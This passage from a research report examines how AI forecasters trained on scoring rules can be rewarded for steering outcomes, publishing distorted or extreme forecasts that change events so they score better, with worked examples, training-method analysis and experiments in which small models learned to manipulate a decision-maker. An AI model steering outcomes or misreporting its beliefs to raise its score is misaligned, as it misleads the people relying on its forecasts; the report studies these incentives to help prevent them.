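unless that would take the forecast below 0% or above 100%. The next table gives the results for a fixed point of 30%. The last column shows roughly how many honest and how many steered forecasts someone would have to compare before the difference in average scores was twice its standard error.

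| Response slope (α) | Best-scoring forecast | Chance of the event after publication | Improvement in expected score | Forecasts of each kind needed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 33.75% | 28.9% | 0.00225 | 44,000 |
| 0.01 | 29.8% | 30.0% | 0.000004 | 16 billion |
| 0.1 | 27.5% | 29.75% | 0.0005 | 1.2 million |
| 0.3 | 15% | 25.5% | 0.009 | 6,300 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 3% | 0.18 | 8 |

With a negative slope, the forecaster scores best by exaggerating. In the hospital readmission example, publishing 33.75% instead of 30% would overstate a preventable risk, and the extra care would make readmission less likely and so easier to predict. The patient may benefit, but the hospital can no longer rely on the forecast as an accurate estimate of the risk.

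For fixed points above 50%, the forecast shifts in the opposite direction. At exactly 50%, the forecaster gains nothing by shifting if the slope is below 1/2. If the slope is steep enough, the best forecast is 0% or 100%. For a fixed point of 30%, this happens at any slope of 0.375 or more.

### How large the errors can be

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* derives the same formula and proves that the problem arises under every strictly proper scoring rule, not only the Brier score. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster without influence can get the best expected score only by forecasting honestly. With influence of this kind, an honest forecaster can improve its expected score by shifting its forecast slightly, unless the true chance is 0%, 50% or 100%.

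The paper also considers penalizing forecasters when an audit finds that they misreported, which reduces the shift but doesn't remove it. In the example with a slope of 0.3, an expected penalty of 0.4 times the squared shift would reduce the shift from 15 points to 7.5. If extreme forecasts instead make the outcome less certain, as when a candidate's supporters grow complacent, the best-scoring forecast is closer to 50% than the honest one.

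Oesterheld and colleagues calculated limits on these errors. For a yes-or-no question with a constant slope α between 0 and 1, the best-scoring forecast can differ from the resulting probability by at most α/2, or 15 percentage points when α is 0.3. It can differ from the fixed point by at most α/(2(1 − α)), or about 21 points. The gaps in the example are 10.5 and 15 points, fairly close to these limits.

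They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each. On average, the best-scoring forecast's error was equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The location of the fixed point predicted the size of the error slightly better than the strength of the influence did. These figures are for an ideal forecaster that predicts exactly how people will react and maximizes only its score. A real forecaster that mispredicted those reactions could make larger or smaller errors.

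In the bank example, accurate forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of a run both had an expected score of 0.09, but a forecaster can get a better, lower score by publishing an inaccurate forecast. Publishing 3% has an expected score of 0.078, and publishing 100% has the best available, 0.054. The forecaster would therefore gain the most by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the chance of one to 94.6%. 100% scores better than 3% because of the shape of the invented curve, and a different curve could reverse that.

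### How the mix of questions matters

A training set usually contains questions with very different exposure. Suppose a share *s* of the questions have a slope of α and the rest have a slope of zero, but the model can't tell which are which. It then has to shift its forecasts on all of them by the same amount, which makes it less accurate on the insulated questions without any benefit. The best shift becomes

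*d* = −*s*α(1 − 2*q*) / (2(1 − 2α*s*))

If *q* and α are still 0.3 but only a fifth of the questions are exposed, the best shift is about −0.014, which lowers the forecast from 30% to 28.6% instead of to 15%.

If the model can tell which questions are exposed, it can apply the full shift of −0.15 to those and answer the others honestly. Its average gain per question is then about 11 times what it would be if it had to treat all questions alike. Telling them apart may not be hard, because the wording often shows which questions are exposed. For example, a question about what an executive will say on a call is plainly more exposed than one about tomorrow's temperature.

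For such a model, the share of exposed questions mainly affects how quickly it learns to steer. A single outcome is a very noisy signal. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of these systems, warns that rewarding a model on one outcome can teach it to rationalize whatever happened. In the example with a slope of 0.3, steering improves the expected score by 0.009, but scores for the same forecast typically vary between questions by 20 to 30 times that amount.

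Suppose a company publishes one forecast on each of 500 questions a day, 100 of which have a slope of 0.3. Collecting the 6,300 honest and 6,300 steered forecasts in the table would take about four months. If only 10 of the daily questions had that slope, it would take about three and a half years. These times show how easily noise could hide the reward for steering, but they don't predict how long a model would take to learn it, because gradual training can start to change a model before the difference is statistically clear.

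The strength of the exposure matters more than the number of exposed questions. The gain from steering grows roughly with the square of the slope α, and faster than that as α approaches 1/2. Ten questions with a slope of 0.3 offer a total improvement of 0.09, while a thousand questions with a slope of 0.03 offer only about 0.04. It would take about 2,700 elections like the hypothetical one in an earlier section, which had a slope of 0.009, to match one question with a slope of 0.3. A few questions about individual speakers could therefore provide most of the reward for steering in a training set made up mainly of questions about elections and interest rates.

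### Settled and open training questions

Training can reward steering only if the model makes its forecast before the outcome is fixed. A *settled training question* is one whose outcome was already fixed when the model made its forecast, and an *open training question* is one whose outcome was still undecided. Settled questions have a slope of zero whatever their subject. For example, a developer could now train a model on whether Coinbase's chief executive would say "web3" on the October 2025 earnings call. That question was highly exposed at the time, but no forecast made today can change what he said.

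A settled question can still test a language model's forecasting if the outcome came after the model's training text ends, because the model hasn't learned the answer. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model on more than 2,100 questions that Polymarket had resolved. The model searched the web for evidence, while filters blocked anything published after each question's cutoff date.

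Developers prefer questions whose outcomes are already known, mainly because they give faster feedback. *OpenForecaster*, a paper about training a forecaster on past news, argues that predicting events that haven't happened yet would give "too slow a feedback loop", because developers would have to wait at least weeks for a useful signal.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shortened the wait for outcomes by asking about the next day. At 8 p.m. each day, the model being trained searches the web and then answers a new set of questions. The system stores its answers, looks up the outcomes the following evening and then updates the model. It discards any question whose outcome it can't find by then. Over five days, it discarded about 36% of the questions.

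Training on questions that are still open makes steering possible but doesn't by itself reward it. FutureWorld stores the forecasts until it can score them. If nobody reads them before then, they can't affect the outcomes, so the slope is zero, as it is for a settled question. Training rewards steering only if a developer also publishes the forecasts, or acts on them, before the questions resolve. A company that publishes daily forecasts and later trains its model on their scores would meet both conditions.

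The score must also depend on the outcome. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes training a model on questions that were still unresolved when it answered, but another AI scored its work against a list of criteria without knowing the outcome. Even if someone had published those forecasts, the model couldn't have earned a better score by changing what happened.

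### Which training methods reward steering

If a developer trains on published forecasts of open questions, the result depends on how the training method assigns credit. The simplest method takes the outcome as given and calculates how the score would have changed if the forecast had been slightly higher or lower. If the AI publishes 15% and the chance of the event becomes 25.5%, the corrections push the forecast up on average, because the event happens more often than 15% of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues show that training like this leads towards fixed points, where the forecast equals the chance of the event after publication. The model is rewarded for matching the outcome, but not for making it easier to predict.

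Language models usually write their forecasts as text, and developers train them with *policy gradients*. In these methods, the model produces several answers, and training makes the ones that scored well more likely, whatever the reason for their scores. This includes answers that scored well because they changed the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that policy gradients can therefore train a forecaster to steer outcomes.

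Policy gradient methods differ in what they compare a score with. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which Turtel and colleagues, Afifi and colleagues, and Han and colleagues used, the model gives several answers to the same question. The method subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, so training favors answers that beat the average. Turtel and colleagues also used a method called ReMax, in which they subtracted a *learned baseline*, a separately trained estimate of the expected score.

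This difference can determine whether the model learns to steer. Suppose it gives four answers, a developer publishes one of them, and all four get their scores from the same outcome. The fixed point is again 30% and the slope 0.3. If the developer publishes the 15% answer, the chance of the event becomes 25.5%:

| Answer | Expected Brier score | Compared with the group average (0.1985) | Compared with a learned baseline of 0.210 |
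|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (published) | 0.2010 | 0.0025 worse | 0.0090 better |
| 25% | 0.1900 | 0.0085 better | 0.0200 better |
| 30% | 0.1920 | 0.0065 better | 0.0180 better |
| 40% | 0.2110 | 0.0125 worse | 0.0010 worse |

Every answer's expected score includes the same uncertainty term, *f*(1 − *f*), which is 0.190 here. Subtracting the group average cancels this term, so only each answer's distance from 25.5% affects how it compares with the others. The published answer improved every answer's score by making the event less likely, but it was one of the furthest from 25.5%, so GRPO makes it less common. With a slope below 1/2, this kind of training leads towards the fixed point.

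The learned baseline is the score the model normally gets on such a question, in this case 0.210 for an honest 30%. It doesn't depend on which answer the developer published, so it doesn't cancel the uncertainty. The 15% answer beats the baseline by 0.009, which is the full benefit of steering. If the developer publishes one answer in four at random, the effect is smaller because the model also learns from the three unpublished answers to match the outcome, and it ends up about 2.4 points below the fixed point. If the model gives only one answer to each question and the developer publishes it, the shift is the full 15 points.

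GRPO loses this protection if each answer has its own outcome. For example, a simulation could run a separate copy of an imaginary town for each forecast and record how the residents react. The 15% answer would then have the best expected score of the four, and training would make it more common.

### Overconfidence that looks like steering

GRPO can also make a forecaster overconfident, which someone could mistake for steering. After subtracting the group's average score, it normally divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained this way to predict chance events became highly overconfident, while models trained with two other methods were well calibrated. The paper attributed the difference to dividing by the standard deviation.

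Suppose an event has a 30% chance and all the answers in a group are close to 30%. If it doesn't happen, the lower answers score slightly better. If it does, the higher answers score better, by a margin more than twice as large. Over many questions, the frequent small pushes down balance the rarer large pushes up, and the forecasts stay near 30%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes all the pushes equally large, so the forecasts drift towards 0% because downward pushes are more common.

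Turtel and colleagues saw this on settled questions. With standard GRPO and no further safeguards, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the top or bottom tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the figure was 7.9%. Some developers now leave the division out. *AlphaBet* (2026), for example, retrained an OpenForecaster-style model without it.

A tendency towards extreme forecasts is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to steer outcomes. Publishing such forecasts could still change outcomes, even if training never rewarded the model for influencing them. For example, if an overconfident model publishes 0% for an event with a fixed point of 30% and a slope of 0.3, the chance of the event falls to 21%.

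### An experiment in which steering pays

*Joint Scoring Rules* reports experiments on small models trained in a setting where steering a decision can raise their scores. Each model predicts the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision-maker then chooses an action, usually one with good predicted results. The model is scored only on its prediction for the chosen action. Like the forecaster who misled a manager about plan A, it can therefore score better by making actions with uncertain results look bad.

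The models learned to steer the decision-maker. Their predictions for the chosen action kept improving, but their average accuracy across all eight actions rose early on and then dropped sharply. At that point the decision-maker's results stopped improving, but they kept improving with models whose scoring didn't reward steering. The paper suggests that the problem reinforces itself, because once a model's prediction for an action is badly wrong, the scoring rewards it more for keeping the decision-maker from choosing that action.

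In a second experiment, the researcher continued training models that had already learned to steer, but no longer rewarded steering, much like training on historical data. This made them steer less, but a method that scored two differing predictions against each other reduced steering faster and by more. Switching a steering model's training to settled questions might therefore reduce its steering only slowly.

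Steering was easy to learn in these experiments because the researcher deliberately let the training method calculate how each prediction would affect the decision. No developer can do this with real voters or investors. The models were also far simpler than language models, and they influenced a choice between actions, not the outcome that a single published forecast predicts. The results show that a model can learn to steer when training clearly rewards it, but not that ordinary forecasting data would reward it clearly enough.

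The training method also matters when people act only above a threshold, like the government that evacuates a valley when the forecast exceeds 50%. *Joint Scoring Rules* uses a similar example from intensive care to show that ordinary training, which takes outcomes as given, never converges in such a case, because forecasts below the threshold turn out too low and forecasts above it turn out too high. A forecaster trained to choose whichever forecast scores best settles exactly at the threshold, where nobody acts.

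### Selection can reward what training doesn't

Developers may also reward steering when they choose between models. Suppose a company trains ten forecasters on settled questions, publishes each one's forecasts for a year and keeps the one with the best record. The training would not have rewarded steering, but if one forecaster's published forecasts happened to make outcomes more certain, its record would have improved and the company would have been more likely to keep it.

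In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson describe a similar problem that arises when developers search for the best settings of a training method. Even if the method treats outcomes as fixed, a search that judges settings by the total score of the resulting forecasters will favor settings that produce steering. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that economic competition could also encourage steering, since customers could prefer forecasters with good records without knowing how those forecasters achieved them.

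This kind of selection is slow for the same reason that learning is. With a slope of 0.3, it may take thousands of forecasts to distinguish a steering model from a lucky one. But if customers judge forecasters mainly on highly exposed questions, a few dozen might be enough.

### Could a model learn to steer without any reward for it?

Steering can't improve a model's score in training if the developer never trains on a forecast that anyone saw before the question resolved, which is the argument for careful credit assignment. Treutlein and Hudson say that a model trained only on historical data may never learn to choose its forecasts for their effects, since doing so "yields no advantage on the training data".

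A sufficiently capable model could steer outcomes without first discovering how by trial and error. It could learn from its training text that forecasts can cause bank runs, and combine this with the fact that the Brier score rewards certainty the first time someone publishes its forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists this among the main ways steering could arise without a direct reward. It also warns of models that learn to search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score.

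The disagreement is about what a model learns when training rewards accurate forecasts. One forecaster might report the probability it would still believe after publication, while another reports whichever number it expects to score best. They always give the same answers on settled questions, so neither training nor testing on those questions can tell them apart. On a published question with a fixed point of 30% and a slope of 0.3, the first reports 30% and the second reports 15%.

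Careful credit assignment removes the reward for becoming the second forecaster, but a model could still become that forecaster. Treutlein and Hudson acknowledge that a model can end up pursuing a different goal in new situations even if its training gave it the right incentives.

A model that was not rewarded for steering would start to steer only if it cared about its score and had not simply learned a good method for estimating probabilities. It would also have to recognize that people will read its forecast, and predict their reactions well enough to gain from them. The last condition is hard to meet when the slope is small. If a forecaster shifts a 30% forecast to 15% because it wrongly believes that the slope is 0.3 when it is zero, its expected score worsens from 0.210 to 0.2325, a loss two and a half times as large as the gain it expected. A cautious model that cares about its score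 would therefore have little reason to steer unless it was fairly sure of its influence.

Neither side has much direct evidence. The experiments in *Joint Scoring Rules* either rewarded steering from the start or trained it away. They didn't test whether a capable language model would begin to steer after training only on settled questions. Developers can avoid relying on the answer by keeping forecasts secret until questions resolve, making forecasters compete with one another, or using models only on questions their forecasts can't influence.

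### Training on a model's own later forecasts

The Redwood Research post *Recursive forecasting* assumes that a model does care about its score. It addresses how to get honest long-range forecasts from a model that wants a reward soon after it answers. Arun proposes a chain of short forecasts. For example, in August the model predicts its September forecast of its October forecast of the November election result. Each forecast is scored against the next one, and the last is scored against the election result.

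The final comparison with the real result is essential, because without it the model could give any forecasts that agreed with one another. If the October forecast has to match the real result, the September forecast has to match an October forecast constrained by that result, and so on back to August.

Under this scheme, a model could improve its score by publishing a forecast that influences its next one. Suppose the score at each step is the squared difference between two successive forecasts, so lower is better. The expected score is then the squared gap between the current forecast and the average later one, plus the variance of the later one. If the September forecast is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, an honest August forecast of 40% has an expected score of 0.04. If publishing 40% in August ensured that the September forecast was also 40%, the expected score would fall to zero. The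 model would therefore gain from making its later forecasts more predictable, for example by discouraging a candidate from running a risky campaign.

Arun recommends the method mainly for questions whose answers the forecasts don't substantially affect, and notes that self-fulfilling forecasts are a problem for any forecasting scheme. The problem could become much harder if the AI also acts in the world between forecasts, because it could then work towards the answer it predicted. Forbidding the AI from acting between forecasts would make it less useful.

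Arun also considers whether a model might cooperate with its later versions to make rewards easier to get. For example, an August forecast could nudge events towards a result that would be easy for the October model to predict. Arun is unsure how serious this is, because a model that only answers the same question repeatedly has few ways to shape the world, but thinks it would have more if its forecasts were influential.

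The proposal also requires developers to explain the scoring to the model and convince it that they will follow through. That may encourage honest forecasts on questions a forecast can't influence, but when a forecast can influence the outcome, a model that cares about its score also learns exactly what it would gain by steering.

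## How much of the training data for AI forecasters is open to influence?

Nobody seems to have published a count of the training questions that a forecast could influence. Published examples and category tables suggest that a forecast could have influenced the outcomes of between 8% and 33% of the questions in one large collection while they were open. But in the training runs that researchers have described, practically none of the data gave a model a chance to influence an outcome that affected its score. Most outcomes were already fixed when the model answered, and nobody seems to have published the forecasts for the rest in time to affect them.

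### Where the questions come from

Turtel and colleagues trained their models on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, picking a random forecast date between each question's opening and its scheduled close. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 questions written by software. The researchers used each question once, in date order, but already had all the answers. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes earlier training that also used resolved Polymarket questions.

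In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained OpenForecaster on questions generated from about 248,000 news articles. *Forbes*, CNN, *Hindustan Times*, Deutsche Welle and *The Irish Times* published the articles between June 2023 and April 2025. One language model wrote questions that the articles answered, and another removed bad questions and hints to the answers, leaving 52,183 questions. The answers are mostly names and places. The set has few questions about prices or counts because the researchers removed questions with numeric answers, which cut the set from 150,500 questions to 62,279.

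Afifi and colleagues trained their model on 2,113 Polymarket questions, of which 40% were about politics and 34% about cryptocurrency or finance. The rest covered weather, AI and other subjects. The model forecast each outcome as of a date 7 to 90 days before the question resolved, and they kept only questions whose market price on that date was between 10% and 90%. This filter probably raised the share of questions open to influence, because a small influence matters most when the outcome is undecided.

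Two systems were trained on questions that were still open. Han and colleagues gathered about 2,000 candidate questions a day from 72 websites, then chose 500 spread evenly across subjects. One question was whether the next day's highest temperature in Dallas would be 84–85°F. Eight days of training would have produced about 2,600 usable questions, not counting those whose outcomes the system couldn't find in time.

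The other system, described in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, used 1,646 questions to teach a model how to organize its research and 680 more for reinforcement learning. The questions came from Polymarket, Kalshi and a language model that wrote questions based on about 800 websites. Neither stage used the outcomes. The researchers chose examples of good research for the model to copy without considering whether the final forecast had been right.

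### Scoring against market prices

A developer can score forecasts against the current market price instead of waiting for outcomes. Levy's Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025, posted online in June 2026), did this with the 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions on Polymarket.

Levy argued that single outcomes are a noisy training signal. A model that gives a die a one-in-six chance of landing on six is right, but it scores badly each time a six comes up. Training it against a market price of 17 cents would reward that answer every time. When Levy instead trained models on the outcomes of resolved questions, they ended up answering 50% to everything, although Levy has since said that a flaw in the training method weakens this result.

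Market prices are themselves exposed. A published forecast can lead traders to move a price even if nobody can change the event. Whether a model gains from moving the price depends on the scoring formula. If the score is the squared gap between forecast and price, the model does best by matching the price and gains nothing by moving it. But Levy's main experiment used *cross-entropy*, which for a forecast *p* and a price *m* is

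−*m* ln *p* − (1 − *m*) ln(1 − *p*)

Lower scores are better, and a forecast that matches the price exactly scores 0.69 when the price is 50% but 0.33 when it is 90%. A forecaster that could move prices would therefore improve its score by pushing them towards 0% or 100%. Levy's models couldn't do this, because Levy recorded each price before the models answered.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to correct other models' forecasts, using outcomes and human forecasts. For Polymarket questions, past market prices served as the human forecasts.

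Researchers also use prices to test forecasters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that ForecastBench judges forecasts on unresolved questions against the human crowd's forecast, which a system can match by looking it up. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, measured how far four models' forecasts were from the prices of open Polymarket questions. If traders began to follow published AI forecasts, tests like these would partly compare AI forecasts with themselves.

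### Exposure during training

The next table shows which training sets combined undecided outcomes with scores that depended on them, as a reward for steering requires.

| Training set | Questions | Outcomes when the model answered | What the score depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 10,000, plus 100,000 written by software | Fixed | Outcomes |
| Chandak and colleagues | 52,183 | Fixed | Outcomes |
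| Dai and colleagues | 7,824 | Fixed | Outcomes and human forecasts |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 | Fixed | Outcomes |
| Han and colleagues | About 2,600 | Undecided | Outcomes |
| *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* | 2,326 | Undecided | Written criteria for good research |
| Levy | 512 | Mostly undecided | Market prices |

Outcomes affected the score on about 175,000 of these questions, though some probably appear in more than one set. Only about 1.5% of the 175,000 were still undecided when the model answered, and all of those were in Han and colleagues' system. Even for those questions, the response slope was zero if nobody else saw the forecasts in time.

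This evidence covers published research, and much less is public about how companies that sell forecasts train their models. If a company trained on the scores of forecasts its customers had already read, it would matter a great deal whether its questions were about outcomes those customers could influence.

### Why subject labels mislead

Dai and colleagues provide one of the most detailed breakdowns by subject, covering 11,355 resolved questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, including those they set aside for testing.

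| Subject | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Politics and governance | 6,163 | 54% |
| Economics and business | 1,960 | 17% |
| Arts and recreation | 878 | 8% |
| Security and defense | 629 | 6% |
| Science and technology | 489 | 4% |
| All other subjects | 1,236 | 11% |

The mix depends heavily on the platform. Politics makes up 63% of the Polymarket questions but 40% of those from Metaculus.

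These labels are a poor guide to exposure. The exposed share would be at least 77% if every question about politics, economics and security were exposed, but it could be close to zero if none were. "Politics" can include both the next word a president will say and the certified result of last month's election. Turtel and colleagues quote a question about whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event that day, which he could have decided on the spot. The politics questions in Lu (2025), *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, include when Kamala Harris and Trump would debate, which two campaigns could settle between them, and the candidates' average favorability in polls, which depended on thousands of people.

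Questions with nearly the same wording can differ in whether a forecast could influence the outcome. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* describes a question about whether anyone would say "leprechaun" in an episode of the television series *President Curtis*. If the episode was already finished, no forecast could change the script, though a forecast could influence what someone says in a live speech.

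The labels can also be inconsistent. Dai and colleagues removed Polymarket's sports questions, then asked a language model to sort the rest by subject. It labeled 226 of the remaining Polymarket questions as sports.

Kalshi's own labels are more useful because they include "mentions" as a separate category. Dai and colleagues tested their model on 3,208 Kalshi questions, and 425 of them (13%) were mentions. On platforms without this label, such questions may fall under politics or entertainment.

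### Rating questions one by one

Researchers could get a better estimate by rating how open each question is to influence. They would first have to specify who sees the forecast and when. A forecast in a popular chatbot reaches far more people than one in a research paper, and a forecast of November's electric car sales could influence those sales if people see it in October, but hardly at all if they see it in December.

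For each question, a rater would then estimate reach, lead time and outcome elasticity, multiply them to get the size of the slope, and record whether the forecast is likely to be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. A short scale for elasticity, such as 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, helps because raters can't reliably distinguish 0.04 from 0.05. Raters could give a low and a high value to show how unsure they are.

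At least two raters should label the same random sample without seeing each other's answers. The percentage of questions they agree on can be misleading, because some agreement happens by chance. If each rater calls 20% of questions exposed, they will agree on 68% of them by chance (0.2² + 0.8²). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

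Language models could rate thousands of questions cheaply, but Spiro found that they make similar mistakes when forecasting. If they also make similar mistakes when rating questions, agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two people. At least one rater should therefore be human.

If 20% of questions are exposed, a random sample of 400 would estimate that share to within about four percentage points. The sample could still miss rare questions with very steep slopes, so researchers should also sample extra questions about speeches, small counts and decisions made by one person, then adjust the estimate for the oversampling.

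### Sixteen real questions

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) provides a good set of questions to try this on. The researchers, from FutureSearch, used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about late 2025 and sorted them into 12 topics. They built the questions to test forecasters, not to train them. All the models used research gathered in late October 2025, although some made their forecasts later.

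The table covers the first two questions the paper quotes for each of the eight largest topics, which together contain 88% of the set. The ratings are one rater's rough judgments and assume that popular chatbots had given everyone the same forecast in mid-October 2025.

| Question (shortened) | Reach | Lead time | Elasticity | Size of slope | Likely sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will US regulators approve the eye drug reproxalap? | 0.5 | 1 | 0–0.01 | 0–0.005 | Either |
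| Will the EU publish recycled-plastic rules for new cars? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0–0.01 | 0–0.0025 | Either |
| Will US measles cases reach 2,000? | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0–0.1 | 0–0.005 | Negative |
| Will three states pay to keep national parks open in a shutdown? | 0.5 | 1 | 0.01–0.1 | 0.005–0.05 | Either |
| Will a December report project low US corn stocks? | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0–0.01 | 0–0.0005 | Either |
| Will electric cars reach 6.5% of Italy's new registrations in November? | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0–0.03 | 0–0.0015 | Either |
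| Will a NATO country shoot down a Russian drone over NATO territory? | 0.5 | 1 | 0–0.03 | 0–0.015 | Either |
| Will Bulgaria have eight new F-16 jets in the country? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0–0.01 | 0–0.0025 | Either |
| Will the US Supreme Court combine two citizenship cases? | 0.5 | 1 | 0–0.01 | 0–0.005 | Either |
| Will a congressional committee announce an inquiry into FBI firings? | 1 | 1 | 0.01–0.1 | 0.01–0.1 | Either |
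| Will New Zealand recognize the State of Palestine? | 1 | 1 | 0–0.03 | 0–0.03 | Either |
| Will Israel's parliament dissolve and set an early election? | 1 | 1 | 0.01–0.1 | 0.01–0.1 | Either |
| Will the Toronto Maple Leafs lead their ice hockey division? | 1 | 1 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | None |
| Will Coco Gauff be named women's tennis player of the year? | 0.5 | 1 | 0.01–0.1 | 0.005–0.05 | Positive |
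| Will there be at least 15 named Atlantic storms? | None | Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | None |
| Will there be at least three of the strongest class of solar flare? | None | Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | None |

A question counts as exposed here if its slope is at least 0.01, meaning that raising the forecast from 0% to 100% would move the outcome's probability by at least one percentage point. Two of the 16 questions meet this test on the low ratings and six on the high ones. After weighting each pair by the size of its topic, the exposed share is 10% on the low ratings and 32% on the high ones.

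The low ratings for regulators are fairly plausible. Bosse and colleagues noticed that large institutions almost never carried out a plan within three months of announcing it, and a forecast is unlikely to speed them up much. The ratings for committees and politicians are less certain, because a few people can make an announcement in a day.

Each topic has only two questions, so changing one rating can shift the total by several points. The researchers also picked the examples to illustrate each topic, and may not have done so at random. The 10% and 32% figures therefore illustrate the method, and a proper study could easily find a share outside that range.

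### An estimate for a training set

The same ratings give a rough estimate for Dai and colleagues' much larger collection. Across the five topics closest to politics (regulation, US government, security, courts and Gaza diplomacy), 14% of questions are exposed under the low ratings and 39% under the high ones. If those shares also hold for the collection's 6,163 politics questions, and 0% to 25% of its other questions are exposed, then 8% to 33% of the whole collection is exposed.

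Given these shares, the formula for a mixed training set gives the best shift for a model that can't tell which questions are exposed. In this table, the accurate forecast is 30%. The slopes of 0.01 and 0.06 are the averages for exposed questions on the low and high ratings, and 0.3 is the steeper slope from earlier examples.

| Share of questions exposed | Slope on those questions | Best-scoring forecast if the model can't tell which are exposed | Best-scoring forecast on exposed questions if it can |
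|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.01 | 29.98% | 29.8% |
| 33% | 0.06 | 29.6% | 28.6% |
| 33% | 0.3 | 27.5% | 15% |

The formula assumes that someone publishes every forecast before the question resolves, and that the training method rewards steering. Neither seems true of the known training sets, so models trained on them should have learned to answer 30%.

The slope again matters more than the share of exposed questions. Exposed questions are about four times as common in the second row as in the first, which multiplies the total reward for steering by about four if the model can identify them. The second row's steeper slope multiplies that reward by another 40.

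### Counting by influence

Because the reward grows roughly with α², counting questions can hide which ones matter most. Suppose a developer trained on the 3,208 Kalshi questions that Dai and colleagues used for testing, and published every forecast in time. If the 425 mentions questions had a slope α of 0.3 and the others had a slope of 0.03, mentions would be 13% of the questions but about 94% of the total α². Squaring also stops self-fulfilling and self-defeating questions from canceling out, as they would in an average slope.

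A slope of 0.3 may be too high for most mentions, since many speakers never see the odds or don't care about them. But a few steep slopes would be enough. Han and colleagues' daily test, which is separate from their training data, includes a question that lists 22 words or phrases Google might say on its next earnings call, including "banana". Anyone speaking for Google on the call who had seen the list could say those words deliberately, as Coinbase's chief executive did on his company's call.

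Some questions are about forecasts themselves. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found one on a prediction market that asked, "Will the % chance of 'YES' on this market close above 50%?" If traders trusted a published forecast of 90%, they would buy "yes" and make the forecast come true, so the slope could be close to 1. Karkar and Chopra discarded the question because it did not measure forecasting skill. Dai and colleagues also removed Metaculus questions about the site's own community forecasts. Filters like these can remove much of the total influence while removing only a small share of the questions.

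Other common filters may increase the share of questions open to influence. For example, Afifi and colleagues keep only undecided questions. Levy's choice of the most heavily traded markets could raise or lower the share, because those markets are hard to move but attract readers who may act on the odds.

### What developers and platforms would have to publish

Researchers can't calculate a firm number from the text of the questions alone. For each training question, a developer would have to publish:

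- the date of the model's forecast, and the date the outcome became fixed, which may be weeks before the official resolution
- whether anyone outside the training system saw the forecast before then, and roughly how many people did
- whether the score depended on the outcome, a market price or something else
- how many answers the model gave, and whether they all shared one outcome

The last item matters because some training methods cancel the reward for steering when several answers share an outcome.

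Developers that can't release customers' questions could still report summary figures, such as the share of training forecasts that were both published before the outcome and scored on it. If that share is zero, training didn't directly reward steering outcomes, and ratings by subject aren't needed to show this.

Platforms also have page views and records of where news outlets displayed the odds, which would help raters estimate reach, and order books, which would show how easily a forecast could move the price. A label for questions whose outcome one person can decide would be especially useful, because those questions may account for most of the influence. Kalshi already labels such questions about speeches as "mentions", but no similar label seems to exist for resignations, product launches or social media posts.
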